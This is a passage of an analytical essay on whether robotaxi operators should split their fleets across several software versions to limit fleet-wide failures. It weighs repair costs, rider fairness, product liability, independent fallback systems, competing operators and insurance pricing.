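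Security fixes would also take longer in a mixed fleet. If each of four versions has a 90% chance of having a tested fix ready within three days, and the delays are independent, the chance that all four fixes are ready by then is only 66%.

### A known defect has to go from every version

The argument for running several software versions is that nobody knows which one has the next serious fault. That argument no longer applies to a safety defect once engineers have found it. Leaving the defect in a quarter of the fleet protects nobody, and American recall law also requires a remedy for every affected vehicle, whichever version it runs.

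Engineers also have to find out whether the other versions have the same defect, even if those versions have never made the error. They may have to write and test four corrections instead of one. If 5% of corrections introduce a new fault, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the four does, although each fault would reach only a quarter of the vehicles. Copying the new code into every version would save work, but any mistake in it would reach the whole fleet.

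An operator can add variety by keeping some cars on an older release, but engineers will still have to repair that release. Each repair creates a new build that needs its own tests, and each fix copied from the newer release makes the two more alike.

### Who rides in the older car?

A permanent split would also mean giving some riders software that the operator knows is worse. In the example with 20% more crashes, the chance of an injury crash on a five-mile ride is 5 in a million in one half of the fleet and 6 in a million in the other. That difference would hardly influence anyone's choice of taxi, but riders don't get to choose, and it adds up to 22 crashes a year that the operator could have avoided.

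Staged rollouts already split riders between two releases for several weeks at a time, and few people object. The split is justified while engineers don't know which release is safer. The new one is usually better on average but may have an undiscovered fault, while the old one has known weaknesses and a long record, so a rider has no clear reason to prefer either. Once the evidence favours the new release, a staged rollout moves everybody to it, whereas a permanent split keeps half of the riders on the old one for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

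The objection is weaker if the two systems are about equally safe. An operator could require every version to pass the same minimum standard, and assign cars at random so that the less safe version isn't concentrated in poorer districts. It could also tell riders which version they have, though probably few could use the information.

A mixed fleet might weaken the operator's defense in court. In many American states, a person injured by a product can argue that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The operator would have difficulty calling that alternative impractical if half of its own cars were running it on the same day. It could answer that mixing versions makes a mass failure less likely, but the injured person would not have benefited from that.

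### Cheaper ways to limit a shared fault

| Option | Faults it limits | Faults it misses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of two releases for a few weeks | Regressions that show during the overlap | Latent defects in both releases; seasonal or very rare regressions | Road users who wait longer for improvements |
| Independent fallback in every car | Failed main computers; collisions with solid objects | Wrong decisions on a clear road | Operator, for equipment; riders and traffic, for needless stops |
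| Competing operators | Faults in one company's software | Situations hard for every system; faults from a common supplier | Each company's investors; public agencies that deal with all of them |
| Permanent split between two systems | Regressions and latent defects in one system | Situations hard for both systems | Operator; people in and around the weaker cars |

A short overlap adds very little crash risk. Suppose a new release would prevent 1% of the 219 injury crashes a year, and the operator keeps half the fleet on the old release for four more weeks. The expected result is less than a tenth of an extra injury crash. If a similar release came out every four weeks, the overlap would never end, and it would add about one injury crash a year.

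A mixed fleet is probably worth the money for regressions. If half of Waymo's cars had stayed on the earlier release throughout the school-bus episode, there would probably have been about six citations instead of 12. A four-week overlap from mid-September 2025 would have covered the first known event, on 22 September, and perhaps the diagnosis in October. Waymo would also have had an older release still in daily use and ready to take over. An overlap would not have helped with apparently latent defects such as the gate and flood faults.

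An independent fallback is a separate system that brings the car to a safe stop when the main system fails or the car is about to hit something. If the fallback is simple enough not to need machine learning, much of the evidence that it works could remain valid when the main software changes. No other option in the table offers this. However, Zhao and colleagues caution that a new release changes which failures the fallback has to catch.

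Bishop also preferred variety at this level, because a protective system with a different job may prevent an accident even when the main software's specification is wrong. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so the computers never need to agree. This approach is harder to use in a car, which has no shutdown that is safe everywhere.

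The amount of extra hardware depends on how much the fallback has to do. Jha and colleagues note that duplicating the whole driving system in each car takes twice the processors and memory. DiverseAV, their check for damaged chips, uses the original processors but still needs double the memory. A simple fallback would need less, but it would sometimes stop the car unnecessarily. At one needless stop per 10,000 miles, the example fleet would have 60 a day. Backups can also cause failures. In 1981 a timing mismatch between the main computers and a separately programmed backup halted the first launch of the space shuttle 20 minutes before lift-off. If every car has the same fallback, its defects are as widespread as those of the main software.

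A fallback that detects solid objects is probably worth the expense for preventing collisions with poles, gates and towed pickups. It wouldn't have stopped the cars that drove past school buses, because the road ahead of them was clear. Closed lanes and floodwater are intermediate cases. A fallback could in principle detect cones or water too, but each addition would make it more complex and harder to verify.

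How much variety competing operators give a city depends on their market shares. If operator $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the vehicles, the variance of the faulty share is

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = q(1-q)\sum_i w_i^2$$

If one operator runs 80% of a city's driverless vehicles and two others run 10% each, the sum of the squared shares is 0.66, about what 1.5 equal versions would give. The city therefore has much less protection than its three operators suggest. Economists use the same sum to measure market concentration.

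Competition helps against faults confined to one company, including latent ones, and it leaves some service running when a regulator suspends an operator. The drawbacks resemble those of a mixed fleet but fall on different people. Each company's investors pay for a complete driving system, each system must build its own record of miles, and the police must learn how all of them behave. Riders may also end up in the less safe company's cars, but they can choose between companies, and the less safe one has a commercial reason to improve.

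An operator has little to gain from splitting its fleet between two software systems. It would pay for the second system, while much of the benefit would go to emergency services, insurers and other road users during a fleet-wide failure. Insurers could correct this by charging more for uniform fleets, but there is little sign of this so far. At Pony AI's latest renewal, the premium for each seventh-generation robotaxi fell by 19%, from about 50% of the premium for a human-driven taxi in 2025 to about 40%. The company attributes the fall to its safety record, which reflects ordinary operation rather than the risk of a fleet-wide failure.
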